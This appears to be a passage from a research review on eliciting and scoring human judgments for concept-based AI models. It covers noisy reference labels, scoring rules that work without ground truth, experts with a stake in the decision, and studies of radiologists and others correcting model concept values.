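Each CUB-S annotator judged 28 groups of concepts on two photographs. These 56 answers are weaker evidence of the annotator's accuracy than answers to 56 independent test questions, because if a photograph is dark or the bird faces away, many of them will go wrong together. Similarly, a radiologist who mistakes a scanner fault for disease on a chest film may wrongly report a mass, nodular disease and an opacity all at once.

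Calleo's figures are for quantiles, but survey statisticians have a simple formula for yes-or-no answers that come in clusters. With one yes-or-no question from each of the 28 groups, the effective number of answers is 56/(1 + 27*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between the surprises on the same picture.

| Correlation within a picture | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56 |
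| 0.05 | 24 |
| 0.10 | 15 |
| 0.25 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice, removes nearly three quarters of the information. Finding the true correlation would require data, and it could be lower for some sets of concepts. For example, if a beak can have only one shape, an unexpected yes for one shape means a no for the others, so the answers are negatively correlated.

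A clinic testing a radiologist should therefore spread its questions over many films, even though that takes more reading time. If judgments were independent, 56 films with 28 concepts each would be enough to collect Bolger and Rowe's 1,546 judgments. If judgments on the same film had a correlation of 0.1, the clinic would need about 205 films. It should also treat the film as the unit when it calculates margins of error or splits the data for cross-validation, and keep each patient's films together.

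### What remains of each method

These experiments cast more doubt on scoring rules as a way to motivate people than as a way to measure their accuracy. A Brier score still shows which radiologist gave more accurate probabilities, even if neither was paid for accuracy. Small payments may discourage careless default answers, but there is little reason to expect a finely tuned payment formula to produce more honest ones. There is also good reason not to show overseers the formula's details.

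The evidence for testing experts, as Cooke's method does, is stronger than the evidence for the exact weights it assigns them. A long test on varied films can identify a radiologist whose probabilities are badly wrong. The clinic could then weight those who pass equally, or by performance as long as everyone keeps some influence. It should not let one or two people decide the result based on a ten-question test.

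## What a concept judgment can be scored against

Brier scores, seed questions and calibration feedback all compare a radiologist's estimate with a reference answer. If she says there is a 70% chance of a lung lesion, a later CT scan may show whether there was one. For many other concepts, a clinic can compare her estimate only with other radiologists' opinions, and some concepts are too vague to have an exact answer.

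| What settles the concept | Medical example | Possible reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| A better test | A lung lesion on a chest X-ray | CT scan or biopsy |
| Only expert judgment | The grade of a bone spur on a knee X-ray | Verdict of a panel that follows a written standard |
| Nothing exactly | A "prominent" blood vessel, "slight" haziness | Share of experts who would use the word |

### Doubt about a fact and partial fit to a word

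Suppose a radiologist rates "enlarged heart" at 0.6 on two films. By a common rule, a heart is enlarged if it is wider than half the chest. On the first film, fluid hides the heart's edge, so she can't measure the heart's width and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is over the limit. On the second, the edge is sharp and the heart is 51% as wide as the chest. Nobody has told her to use the rule, and she enters 0.6 because "enlarged" seems only partly right for a heart barely bigger than normal.

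With a clearer picture, she could answer yes or no about the hidden edge, but her 0.6 for the heart she has already measured would stay the same.

Calibration is defined only for doubt about a fact, because checking it means counting how many of the reported findings were present. If a heart is "sort of enlarged", there is no outcome to count or to compare with the overseer's report under the Brier rule.

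A clinic can often turn a vague concept into a factual one. It can define an enlarged heart as one wider than half the chest, although a heart at 49% is hardly different from one at 51%. Or it can ask a radiologist for the chance that a randomly chosen colleague would call the heart enlarged. That question has a factual answer, and she is calibrated if, for example, colleagues say yes on 60% of the films she rates at 60%. But the question tests how well she knows her colleagues' use of the word, so a low score doesn't show that she reads films badly.

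The user studies by Bogani and colleagues included partly subjective concepts, such as whether an email puts the reader under "time pressure", and concepts closer to plain fact, such as whether a bird has a "striped chest". For both, the researchers used the dataset's yes-or-no label to decide whether the model had detected the concept correctly. But a participant who feels no pressure from an email labeled "time pressure" hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

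### Weak answers in the bird and X-ray datasets

Even factual concepts often have poor reference answers. In the CUB bird dataset, one online worker labelled each photograph, and the labels were noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced them with the majority label for each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled as having black wings, every crow is labelled that way. Many later researchers have done the same. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that this majority vote improves overall performance but can make a model less fair. The medical equivalent would be to record the typical findings for every pneumonia patient, which would be wrong for patients whose illness looks unusual.

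*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the species labels with the original labels for each photograph. The two agreed on only about 82% of the answers. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers kept only the answers that workers had marked "definitely", so hesitant workers explain little of the mismatch. Some of it arises because the species labels give the species' typical colour even to parts that the photograph doesn't show, such as legs hidden by grass. Some comes from differences within a species, such as those between males and females. The workers also made mistakes, such as describing a bird's body and tail when only its head was in view.

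Models trained on the species labels match them about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model can score this far above 82% only by predicting features that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture. In principle, it could match every label by recognising the species and using that species' list of concepts. They also built a model that scores each concept from a single small patch of the photograph, to see where the evidence came from. For concepts about the bird's body, the patch was close to the correct part only 18% of the time, and the model often relied on the head instead.

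A careful overseer would score worse than the model on such a test. If she described every photograph exactly as the original workers did, 18% of her answers would contradict the species labels. The CUB-S annotators faced a similar problem, because Collins and colleagues graded them against averages for each species. The researchers consider these averages a suitable approximation but stress that they are "not definitive ground truth".

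A question about the colour of a bird's tail is unclear when the tail is out of view. An annotator who recognises the bird can reasonably infer the colour, but should not if they think the question is about what the picture shows. An interface should tell people whether to answer about the bird or the picture. Koh and colleagues avoided the worst cases in their simulated corrections by correcting only concepts that the dataset listed as visible.

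Medical datasets have weak answers too. In the knee experiment, the "true" values that improved the model's predictions came mostly from a single radiologist instead of a consensus. Researchers using the CheXpert X-rays must decide how to label findings that the labelling software recorded as uncertain. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) counts them as absent, while Collins and colleagues set them to 0.5 in one of their experiments. A radiologist who gives such a finding 60% would have a Brier loss of 0.36 if it is counted as absent and 0.01 if it is set to 0.5.

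### What a flawed reference does to a proper rule

Suppose a clinic scores its radiologist against a panel that misses 10% of real lesions and wrongly marks 5% of the films without one. She believes there is a 90% chance of a lesion. The chance that the panel says yes is

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815.

A proper rule rewards her for predicting whatever the clinic scores her against, which is now the panel's verdict. Her best report is therefore 81.5%. In general, if the panel misses a share *m* of lesions and wrongly marks a share *w* of the other films, a person who believes *p* does best to report

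*w* + (1 − *m* − *w*)*p*.

| Belief | 0% | 1% | 4% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best report | 5% | 5.9% | 8.4% | 64.5% | 81.5% | 90% |

The formula assumes that the panel's mistakes don't depend on anything else about the film. If the panel tends to miss faint lesions, her best report on a faint one is lower still.

The imaginary radiologist who gives graded judgments has little financial reason to misreport. At $1 per film, reporting an honest 90% instead of 81.5% loses her 0.7 cents on average. Honest reporting does more damage to her calibration record. She rated 900 films at 1%, and 9 of them had a lesion, but the panel would mark about 53. In Cooke's test for event probabilities, this group alone gives a statistic of about 100, so her calibration score would be practically zero even though her numbers were exactly right. For rare findings, the panel's false alarms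 cause most of the harm. Of the 84 films it would mark out of 1,000, 48 would have no lesion.

A flawed reference can also make a calibrated person look overconfident. In the table, the panel's rate of yes answers is higher than her low numbers and lower than her high ones. This could explain part of the apparent overconfidence in the CUB-S labels, though not the mistakes that Collins and colleagues found by hand. The calibration curve alone doesn't show how much of the overconfidence was real.

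### Correcting for known error rates

If the clinic knows *m* and *w*, it can adjust the payments so that honesty is best again. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted a method that machine-learning researchers use for training on mislabelled data. Let *L*₁ be the loss that the radiologist's report would earn if the lesion were certainly there, and *L*₀ the loss if it were certainly absent. The clinic charges

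- [(1 − *w*)*L*₁ − *mL*₀] / (1 − *m* − *w*) if the panel says yes;
- [(1 − *m*)*L*₀ − *wL*₁] / (1 − *m* − *w*) if the panel says no.

For a report of 90%, the ordinary Brier loss is 0.01 if there is a lesion and 0.81 if there is none. With the panel above, the corrected loss is −0.084 if the panel says yes and 0.857 if it says no. When there is a lesion, the panel says yes 90% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.084) + 0.1 × 0.857 = 0.01. When there is none, the average is 0.81. Both averages match the losses under a perfect reference. Any proper scoring rule stays proper after this correction.

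The correction makes individual payments noisier. If the clinic pays $1 per film minus the loss, she gets $1.08 when the panel agrees with her and 14 cents when it doesn't. The gap between the two payments is 1/(1 − *m* − *w*) times what it would be with a perfect reference, or 1.18 times here. It grows without limit as *m* + *w* approaches 1, where the panel's verdicts contain no information. Some payments can be negative, though the clinic can prevent this by adding a fixed amount to every payment.

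The clinic also has to know the error rates well, especially for rare findings. Suppose it thinks the panel wrongly marks 2% of clear films when the true figure is 5%. A radiologist who believes there is a 4% chance that a finding is present then gets the best expected score by reporting about 7%. To measure the error rates, the clinic needs CT results for some films. It can use the same rates to correct Cooke's test. For the films she rated at 1%, it would compare the share the panel marks with 5.9% instead of 1%.

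Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates without any true answers. Each film goes to three people, and the clinic scores each person against one of the others. If a share *b* of the films have lesions, the method uses three frequencies:

- one person says yes: *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*w*;
- two people both say yes: *b*(1 − *m*)² + (1 − *b*)*w*²;
- all three say yes: *b*(1 − *m*)³ + (1 − *b*)*w*³.

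The clinic counts how often each happens and solves for *b*, *m* and *w*. It must also know whether lesions occur on more or fewer than half of the films, because the frequencies would look the same if yes meant no and no meant yes. If people report probabilities, the software turns each reference report into a random yes or no, using the reported probability as the chance of a yes.

The method catches people who all say yes to everything. The equations then give *m* = 0 and *w* = 1, which means the answers are uninformative, and everyone gets nothing. But it doesn't catch subtler shortcuts that everyone shares. Suppose radiologists say yes whenever a portable scanner took the film, because those patients are usually sicker. Their answers would match one another perfectly, and the method would treat them as perfect readers. Liu and Chen rule this out by assuming that people's errors are independent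 once the truth is fixed, and that each person has the same error rates and strategy on every task.

They tried the method on seven sets of answers from earlier experiments. For one set of questions about US state capitals, the estimates matched the real error rates of 45% and 22%. On images of skin lesions, participants' error rates were 29% for one kind of lesion and 43% for the other, but the method estimated 13% and 29%. That would happen if most people misjudged the same lesions, because agreement on a wrong answer looks like accuracy. With estimates that far off, someone who believed the probability was 90% would score best by reporting about 68%. The scores for skin lesions were also further from the true Brier scores than those for any other set, which suggests the method may do poorly in radiology too.

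Results were better for forecasts of public events. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, tested a later version on 14 datasets and found that its scores reflected people's true accuracy better than scores from other methods that don't use the true answers. Organisers of a project to predict which scientific studies would replicate also gave more weight to people with high surrogate scores. They caution in *Replication Markets* (2020) that, without the true answers, they can't say much about whether they found the best experts.

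### Scoring against a panel's estimate

A panel's verdict can be a probability rather than a yes or no. If its members' probabilities average 60%, the clinic can score the radiologist against 0.6. Himmelstein (2021) lists two ways to do this with the Brier rule. The first takes the squared distance between her report *r* and the panel's estimate *c*, (*r* − *c*)². The second averages the losses for the two possible outcomes, *c*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *c*)*r*². If she reports 70% and the panel estimates 60%, the first gives 0.01 and the second gives 0.25.

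The gap between them is always *c*(1 − *c*), which doesn't depend on her report, so both give her the same incentive. The choice matters when comparing radiologists who read different films, because averaging over outcomes gives a higher loss on films where the panel is unsure, even to someone who agrees with it exactly. The distance is fairer for that comparison.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, prove that scoring a radiologist by the distance between their report and a panel's estimate rewards honesty when the panel's estimates are unbiased. Individual estimates can be wrong, but on films where the true probability is 70%, they must average 70%. If they average only 60% on such films, a radiologist who knows this scores best by reporting 60% instead of 70%.

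A share of votes is therefore a poor reference, because it hides any doubt that the whole panel shares. If every member thinks yes is 70% likely, they all vote yes, and someone who agrees with them would score best by reporting 100%. The average of their probabilities would be a better reference, though averages tend to be underconfident. Witkowski and colleagues correct for this by turning an average of *y* into *y*²/(*y*² + (1 − *y*)²), which moves 70% to 84%. For a vague concept, the share of votes is more suitable, because there is nothing to know beyond how many experts would use the word.

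They tested their proxy on 426 people's forecasts for 98 questions from the geopolitical tournament. Scoring people against the adjusted average predicted their accuracy on other questions almost as well as scoring them against the outcomes. One likely reason is that a crowd's estimate is steadier than a single outcome of 0 or 1, which depends heavily on luck.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reviews several other experiments that paid people according to this kind of score. Atanasov and colleagues asked about unlikely events and found that proxy scoring improved accuracy over unpaid questioning about as much as the Brier rule did. Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and told some of them that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records. This also produced more accurate forecasts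 than unpaid questioning, and they were not significantly less accurate than when pay depended on the real outcomes.

Karger's participants had good reason to think that the superforecasters knew more than they did, and they could not collude with them. A clinic that used its radiologists' average as the proxy would lose both advantages. If all the radiologists reported the base rate of 4% without looking at the films, the average would be 4% and everyone would get full pay. Radiologists who reported honestly would sometimes disagree and earn slightly less. The panel should therefore be a separate group of trusted experts whose accuracy the clinic has tested on films with known answers.

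### Paying people for agreement

The simplest way to score labels without a known correct answer is to reward people for agreeing. In a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish published in 2004, two players label the same picture and score if their labels match. One weakness, according to the review, is that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Similarly, a radiologist rewarded for agreement who recognises a rare disease would do better to name the common one that her colleagues will see.

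Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is meant to fix this by accounting for the base rate. The radiologist answers yes or no. The software uses her answer to calculate the probability that a colleague says yes, then scores that probability against the colleague's actual answer. Suppose 4% of films show a lesion and each reader is right 80% of the time. The probability that the colleague says yes is then 28.6% if the radiologist says yes and 20.6% if she says no. As long as the colleague is honest, the radiologist's honest answer gives the better prediction and so the higher score on average.

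With a Brier payment of up to $1, honest readers earn about 83 cents per film, but they would earn 96 cents if they all said no without looking. Even when everyone else is honest, a reader who sees a lesion and says no loses only 0.6 cents on average. To run the scheme, the clinic would have to know the base rate and the readers' error rates, and for a rare finding it would mostly pay readers to agree on "no".

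Gao and colleagues showed in 2014 that people do find such strategies. Online workers played many rounds of a simple version of peer prediction, with the possible earnings shown on screen, and soon coordinated on false reports that paid more. A group on fixed pay was more truthful. The review notes that the test favoured fixed pay, because players only had to pass on a signal they had already received. People on fixed pay may not make the effort needed for a task like reading an X-ray.

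Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the clinic to know the base rate. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns

log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of radiologists call a blood vessel "prominent" but they had predicted 20% on average. Those who said "prominent" earn log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and the others earn log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13.

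The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. Someone who finds the vessel prominent has a reason to think that others will too, and that people who see it differently will underestimate how many. She should therefore expect her honest answer to be the surprisingly common one. This argument doesn't require a fact about whether the vessel is prominent, so the method suits vague concepts better than most methods do.

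The method needs people to start with the same expectations, but the review reports that in real data they often have very different ones. The original version also needs a large group, though later ones work with two or three people. Answers must come from a list, so a radiologist could choose "probably" but not enter 70%. As with peer prediction, a group can coordinate on false answers that score at least as high as honest ones.

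Most experiments on the truth serum don't test its scoring, because the researchers tell people that honesty will be rewarded. Weaver and Prelec did test it in 2013, by asking people which names they recognised, including some made-up ones. In one experiment, they told participants nothing about honesty and only showed them their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which suggests that the scores themselves had some effect.

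The review covers more than 25 methods for paying without answers and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. For concepts that someone could check at some expense, it also mentions the simpler option of scoring only a random sample of cases, which keeps a proper rule proper. The clinic could have a strong panel review one film in twenty and pay up to $20 for each of those, instead of $1 for every film. The radiologist would not know which films would be reviewed, so she would have the same average incentive on all of them, but her pay would vary more, which matters if she is risk-averse.

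### Which concepts can supply test questions

Concepts that a better test can settle make the best seed questions, but the X-rays with known answers are not a representative sample, because doctors mostly order CT scans for patients whose X-rays look suspicious. Suppose a clinic scans all 40 patients to whom the imaginary radiologist gave 70%, and a random one in twenty of the other 960. The clinic can check her 70% quite well. But there are only 12 lesions among the other 960 patients, and the scans would find fewer than one of them on average, so the clinic would learn almost nothing about her low probabilities. If doctors also use symptoms to choose whom to scan, lesions will be more common among scanned patients than among unscanned patients with the same stated probability. X-rays from patients who had a CT at about the same time for an unrelated reason would make better seed questions.

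A concept such as the grade of a bone spur can supply seeds if a panel follows a written standard and the clinic knows how often another panel would reach a different verdict. The clinic could estimate this by having a second panel grade some of the same films. For words such as "prominent" or "slight", a clinic can test only whether a radiologist predicts how her colleagues use them. It should keep that score separate and not use it to weight her judgments about lesions.

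There is little reason to assume that skill on lesions carries over to the rest. Hanea and Nane doubt that skill carries over even between different ways of asking about facts, and experience helped the paediatricians with chest X-rays but not clearly with throat cultures. The causes of error also differ. A radiologist misjudges a lesion mainly because she can't see it clearly, but she can see a bone spur perfectly and still draw the line between two grades in a different place from the panel. Testing her on ten or twenty biopsied lesions would not reveal that difference. A clinic that wants to weight her judgments on bone spurs has to test her on bone spurs, even though the reference answers are worse than those for lesions.

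## Whether correcting a model still reports a belief

Scoring rules and seed questions assume that the radiologist is answering a question, but nobody asks her one when she corrects a concept model. The screen already shows the model's 20% for "lung lesion", and she decides whether to change it. If she does, she sees the predicted diagnosis change too. Dragging the value to 70% may mean that she thinks there is a 70% chance of a lesion. But she may instead want the patient to have a scan, be curious how the prediction will change, or have stopped at 70% only because the slider started at 20%. If she leaves the value alone, she may agree with it or may not have looked at it.

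### When she cares about the diagnosis

A proper rule makes honesty her best policy only if her report brings her nothing besides the score. Suppose the clinic charges her *k* times the Brier loss for a report *r*. Raising *r* also raises the model's final output, by *b* for each unit of *r*, and each unit of output is worth *v* to her. If she believes *p*, the part of her expected reward that depends on her report is

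*vbr* − *k*(*r* − *p*)².

A small exaggeration costs her next to nothing, while the gain from moving the output grows steadily. The two balance where *vb* = 2*k*(*r* − *p*), so her best report is

*r* = *p* + *vb*/(2*k*).

If her belief is 0.6, the slope *b* is 0.4, and *v* and *k* are both 1, her best report is 0.8. The shift is the same for every belief until the report reaches 0 or 1, so a belief of 0.04 would become a report of 0.24.

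Here *v* is the dollar value she places on moving the model's output from 0% to 100%. One dollar is very low for a doctor who fears missing a cancer. If *v* were $50, with the same slope and a penalty of $1, she would enter 100% whatever she believed. To keep the distortion to two percentage points, the clinic would have to raise *k* to $500 per film.

Exaggerating costs even less when an action depends on a cut-off. In the earlier invented example, the clinic orders a CT scan when the model's probability of malignancy reaches 50%, which happens when "lung lesion" is at 75%. A radiologist who believes 70% can get the scan by entering 75%, and under a Brier payment of $1 this costs her a quarter of a cent on average. If the scan were worth 10 cents to her, she would enter 75% with any belief between about 43% and 75%.

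She may also misreport for unselfish reasons. If she thinks the model underestimates cancer in smokers, and smoking is not one of its concepts, she may raise "lung lesion" to compensate. This may well improve the diagnosis, but her number is no longer her estimate of whether a lesion is present. If a developer later used it as a training label, the encoder would learn to report lesions that are not there.

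### Paying an expert who has a stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) shows how to pay an expert who has a stake in the decision. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in a banquet hall if rain is likely and in the park otherwise, and the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Boutilier pays the forecaster by a proper scoring rule, minus whatever the forecaster gains from the mayor's decision. The deduction cancels the gain, so the forecaster ends up with only the scoring rule's payment. Boutilier proves that every proper payment for such an expert has this form. Under this scheme, the clinic would deduct *vbr* from the radiologist's pay.

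To do this, the clinic has to know *v*. Boutilier shows that if the clinic knows each of the expert's possible gains only to within *δ*, and uses the midpoint of the range as its estimate, the expert can still gain up to *δ* by misreporting. With a *δ* of 10 cents and a Brier payment of $1, her report could be as much as 32 points away from her belief. Few clinics could estimate in dollars how much a doctor wants to avoid missing a cancer, let alone to within 10 cents. The radiologist would also have to accept a pay cut each time the model moved in the direction she wanted.

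Boutilier gives two reasons for optimism. An expert who always wants the same decision as the person paying needs no deduction. The temptation to misreport is also greatest close to the cut-off, where the decision maker hardly cares which way the decision goes, so the resulting mistakes do little harm. Both points would reassure a clinic that only wants sensible decisions about scans, but they are less helpful if the clinic wants to keep the expert's number as a label or use it to test her calibration.

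When experts keep their stakes private, the problem has no complete solution. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that no finite budget can then guarantee an undistorted decision, unless the decision ignores the experts altogether. If the decision is proportional to the average of *n* experts' reports, with slope *ℓ*, the distortion can be at least

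(total stakes / budget) × *ℓ*²/*n*,

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The squared slope also appears in the radiologist's case, where her exaggeration moves the output by *b* times *vb*/(2*k*). The clinic could pay more, ask more people or make the model respond less to corrections. But a film usually has only one reader, and a less responsive model would also respond less to corrections that are right. Wüthrich and colleagues come close to their limit with payments that are largest where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. A clinic could copy this by paying most for the concepts that move the diagnosis most.

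A radiologist's report can also determine whether the clinic learns the right answer. Suppose the clinic pays her $1 minus the Brier loss for each patient who has a scan, and nothing for the others. If she believes there is a 4% chance of a lesion and says so, the patient isn't scanned and she earns nothing. If she reports 75% instead, the patient has a needless scan and the radiologist expects to earn 46 cents.

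Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a general version of this problem, in which an expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome, the decision maker follows the recommendation, and nobody finds out what the alternatives would have led to. A payment that keeps the recommendation honest can strictly reward only one part of the prediction, the action's expected value to the decision maker. A Brier payment for the full prediction would favour actions with predictable results. In their example, the best action has several equally likely outcomes, so the expert recommends another action that is certain to turn out badly. They show that payments without this flaw amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project, much like the business shares Savage had in mind.

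An easier solution for a clinic is to score a random sample of films whether or not the patients had scans, so that the radiologist's report doesn't affect whether she gets a score. If the clinic mainly wants her advice on what to do, it can also ask for that directly. *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a decision maker with any of a broad class of preferences can get an honest recommendation from a single expert.

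Proper scoring rules also assume that the report does not change the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this explicitly in 1956. A radiologist's report does not affect whether a lesion is present, but a high number for "likely to get worse within a month" may lead to treatment that prevents the decline. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that when a report can affect the event, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes. For yes-or-no events, they can make this difference as small as they like if the report has only limited influence, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes.

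These arguments assume that people maximise their expected reward. Most of Healy and Kagel's participants were truthful even when a false report would have paid better, and radiologists may be just as reluctant to exaggerate. But those participants had only a small prize at stake, and a doctor who adjusts a number to get a patient scanned may not think of it as a false report.

### Moving a slider to see what happens

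People also change concept values without meaning to report anything. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues observed this in 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology (*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, 2025). Each participant classified ten photographs as malignant melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept model gave its diagnosis and its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could change each value with a slider, which immediately updated the model's diagnosis. One group also saw heat maps of the parts of the image that had influenced the model.

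Seven of the 12 participants made all 93 interventions, on about 32 of the 120 images they judged between them. The researchers called an intervention an "error correction" if the participant changed that concept only once on the image and set it to at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. They called every other intervention a "feature adjustment".

By this definition, 48 of the interventions were error corrections and 45 were feature adjustments. In 11 cases, the participant ended up close to the model's original value. The next table adds results from a second study, in which 52 people, mostly university staff and students, could use sliders while playing blackjack with advice from a model.

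| | Error corrections | Feature adjustments | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images, no heat maps | 48 | 34 | 6 |
| Skin images, heat maps | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Blackjack, accurate model | 11 | 73 | 15 |
| Blackjack, less accurate model | 72 | 87 | 45 |

The blackjack results are the clearest evidence of exploration. The concepts were facts players could read off the screen, such as the total of their cards, so they had little to be unsure about. The accurate model got 99.8% of the concepts right, which left almost nothing to correct. Yet players with this model made 84 interventions, 73 of them feature adjustments. They were presumably testing how its advice depended on the cards.

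For the skin images, it is harder to tell what an intermediate value meant. A dermatologist who set the slider to 0.7 because she was 70% sure of a plaque would have made a "feature adjustment", and so would a colleague who was testing the model. Someone else might have chosen 0.7 because "plaque" only partly fitted what she saw. A participant who pushed a slider to 1 out of curiosity and left it there would have made an "error correction". Furby and colleagues define feature adjustments to include both doubt about the model's value and exploration, so their counts cannot separate the two, and the 45 adjustments should not be treated as 45 statements of confidence.

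Using the sliders made little difference to the participants' own accuracy. Those who intervened diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who did not and about 70% for the model alone. The participants' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but mostly maintained or reduced the accuracy of the model's diagnoses. The researchers suspect that the model relied on different concepts from those the doctors considered important. With only 12 participants, the study could not have detected a small benefit. The participants also had no patient histories and only one picture of each case.

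Exploration can still be useful. Participants agreed with the model's diagnosis on 82% of the images where they left the sliders alone, although it was right only 70% of the time. They agreed with its original diagnosis on 66% of the images where they moved a slider. Trying out the model may have made them more sceptical of it, or they may have moved the sliders because they already doubted it. Interventions also became less frequent during the study, perhaps because participants had learned how the model behaved. A developer who collected labels during someone's first day with a model would therefore record more exploratory interventions than one who waited a few weeks.

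### Starting from the model's number

Even an overseer who sincerely tries to report her belief may give a different number after seeing the model's. The best evidence comes from an experiment on chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In it, 227 professional radiologists used a slider to give the probability of various findings in 324 past patients. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray. At other times they also saw the patient's clinical history, the probabilities from an AI model trained on the CheXpert data, or both.

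A radiologist who reads the same film twice might remember the AI's number, so the researchers used three designs. In the first, radiologists saw each patient only once. In the second, 33 radiologists read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Their answers moved towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. In the third, 35 radiologists judged each film without the AI and then again with it.

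To measure accuracy, the researchers averaged the probabilities of five experienced chest radiologists and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. The AI agreed with this standard better than 78% of the participating radiologists did. Showing participants the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not make them more accurate on average. It made them more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when the AI's probability was intermediate. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, brought participants' probabilities 4% closer to the standard.

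Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to show how the radiologists combined the two sources. In the version that matched the data best,

log-odds with AI = 0.88 × (her own log-odds) + 0.26 × (the AI's log-odds − the base rate's log-odds).

The low weight of 0.26 means that radiologists relied too little on the AI. The formula also treats the AI's number as independent evidence, although it comes from the same film. A radiologist who has already noticed a faint shadow counts it again when it also affects the AI's number. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect, and it explains how a more accurate AI could make people's judgments worse.

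Suppose that the imaginary radiologist would have said 70% on her own, that the base rate is 4% and that the AI's probabilities are calibrated. If the AI shows 20%, the formula predicts that her report will rise to 77%, because she treats a number well above the base rate as support for a lesion. If the AI shows 1%, her report falls to 59%. These figures are only illustrative, since the researchers fitted the formula to two broad findings (airspace opacity, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest). But they show that the AI's number can move her answer away from it, so a clinic cannot undo the effect by moving every answer a fixed distance away from the AI's number.

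An accurate AI gives her a good reason to change her answer, so the change is not always a bias. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI works. Whether or not the change is a bias, it causes problems for someone collecting labels. If the clinic averages her number with the model's, it counts the model twice. If it trains the model on her number, it feeds some of the model's own output back into it. And a calibration curve fitted to her unaided answers may not fit the answers she gives after seeing the model's value.

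The researchers offered some radiologists a $120 bonus under the binarized scoring rule, told them that their best estimates would maximise the expected payment, and put the formula behind a link. These incentives had no significant effect on the results. The arrangement was close to the one that worked best with the Pittsburgh students. It may have kept the radiologists honest, but someone can report honestly without knowing how to combine two overlapping sources of evidence.

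Radiologists differed in how well they used the AI, and 48% improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite two newer studies of who benefits. Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would. Martin (2026) found that people with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more, which suggests that calibration training might also help radiologists use a model's values.

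The radiologists in this experiment gave their own probabilities, with the AI's probabilities as advice. In a concept model, the overseer usually edits the model's value, so the slider starts at that value. That starting point could bias answers toward it, as the starting point in CUB-S seems to have done.

### The concepts that nobody changes

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest of these studies of people correcting a concept model, with 705 online participants. Of these, 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent ones, and 342 sorted photographs into two species of sparrow. Everyone judged ten items, and the researchers chose them so that the model was right about eight. They assigned each person to one of four conditions:

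| | No help | Model's answer only | Answer and six concepts | Same, with concepts people can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% correct | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds | 73% correct | 79% | 82% | 83% |

On the emails, all three kinds of help were better than no help and did not differ significantly from each other. On the birds, only the two versions that showed concepts were significantly better than no help, and neither was significantly better than showing the model's answer alone.

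People tended to change the concepts that the model had wrong. For the birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. The gap was smaller for the emails, at 22% and 9%, perhaps because the email concepts were more subjective. Two of the researchers, labelling the concepts independently, agreed on 90% for the birds but only 74% for the emails.

But people left most of the model's mistakes alone. Suppose a model gets 90% of its concepts right, and people change its values at the rates seen with the birds:

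| Out of 1,000 concept values | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | 33 | 45 |
| Left alone | 67 | 855 |

Of the 922 values that nobody changed, 7.3% are wrong, compared with 10% of all values before review. A developer who recorded each unchanged value as confirmed by a person would add very little information. The changed values are not reliable either, because the model had been right in 45 of the 78 cases.

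Many of the unchanged values came from people who never used the feature. In the groups that could change concepts, 36% of the email participants and 35% of the bird participants changed nothing on any of the ten items. Even people who do make changes may leave a value alone because they agree with it, haven't checked it, are too unsure to overrule the model, or see that the diagnosis is already right. So when a radiologist leaves the model's 20% unchanged, it doesn't mean that they would have said 20% themselves.

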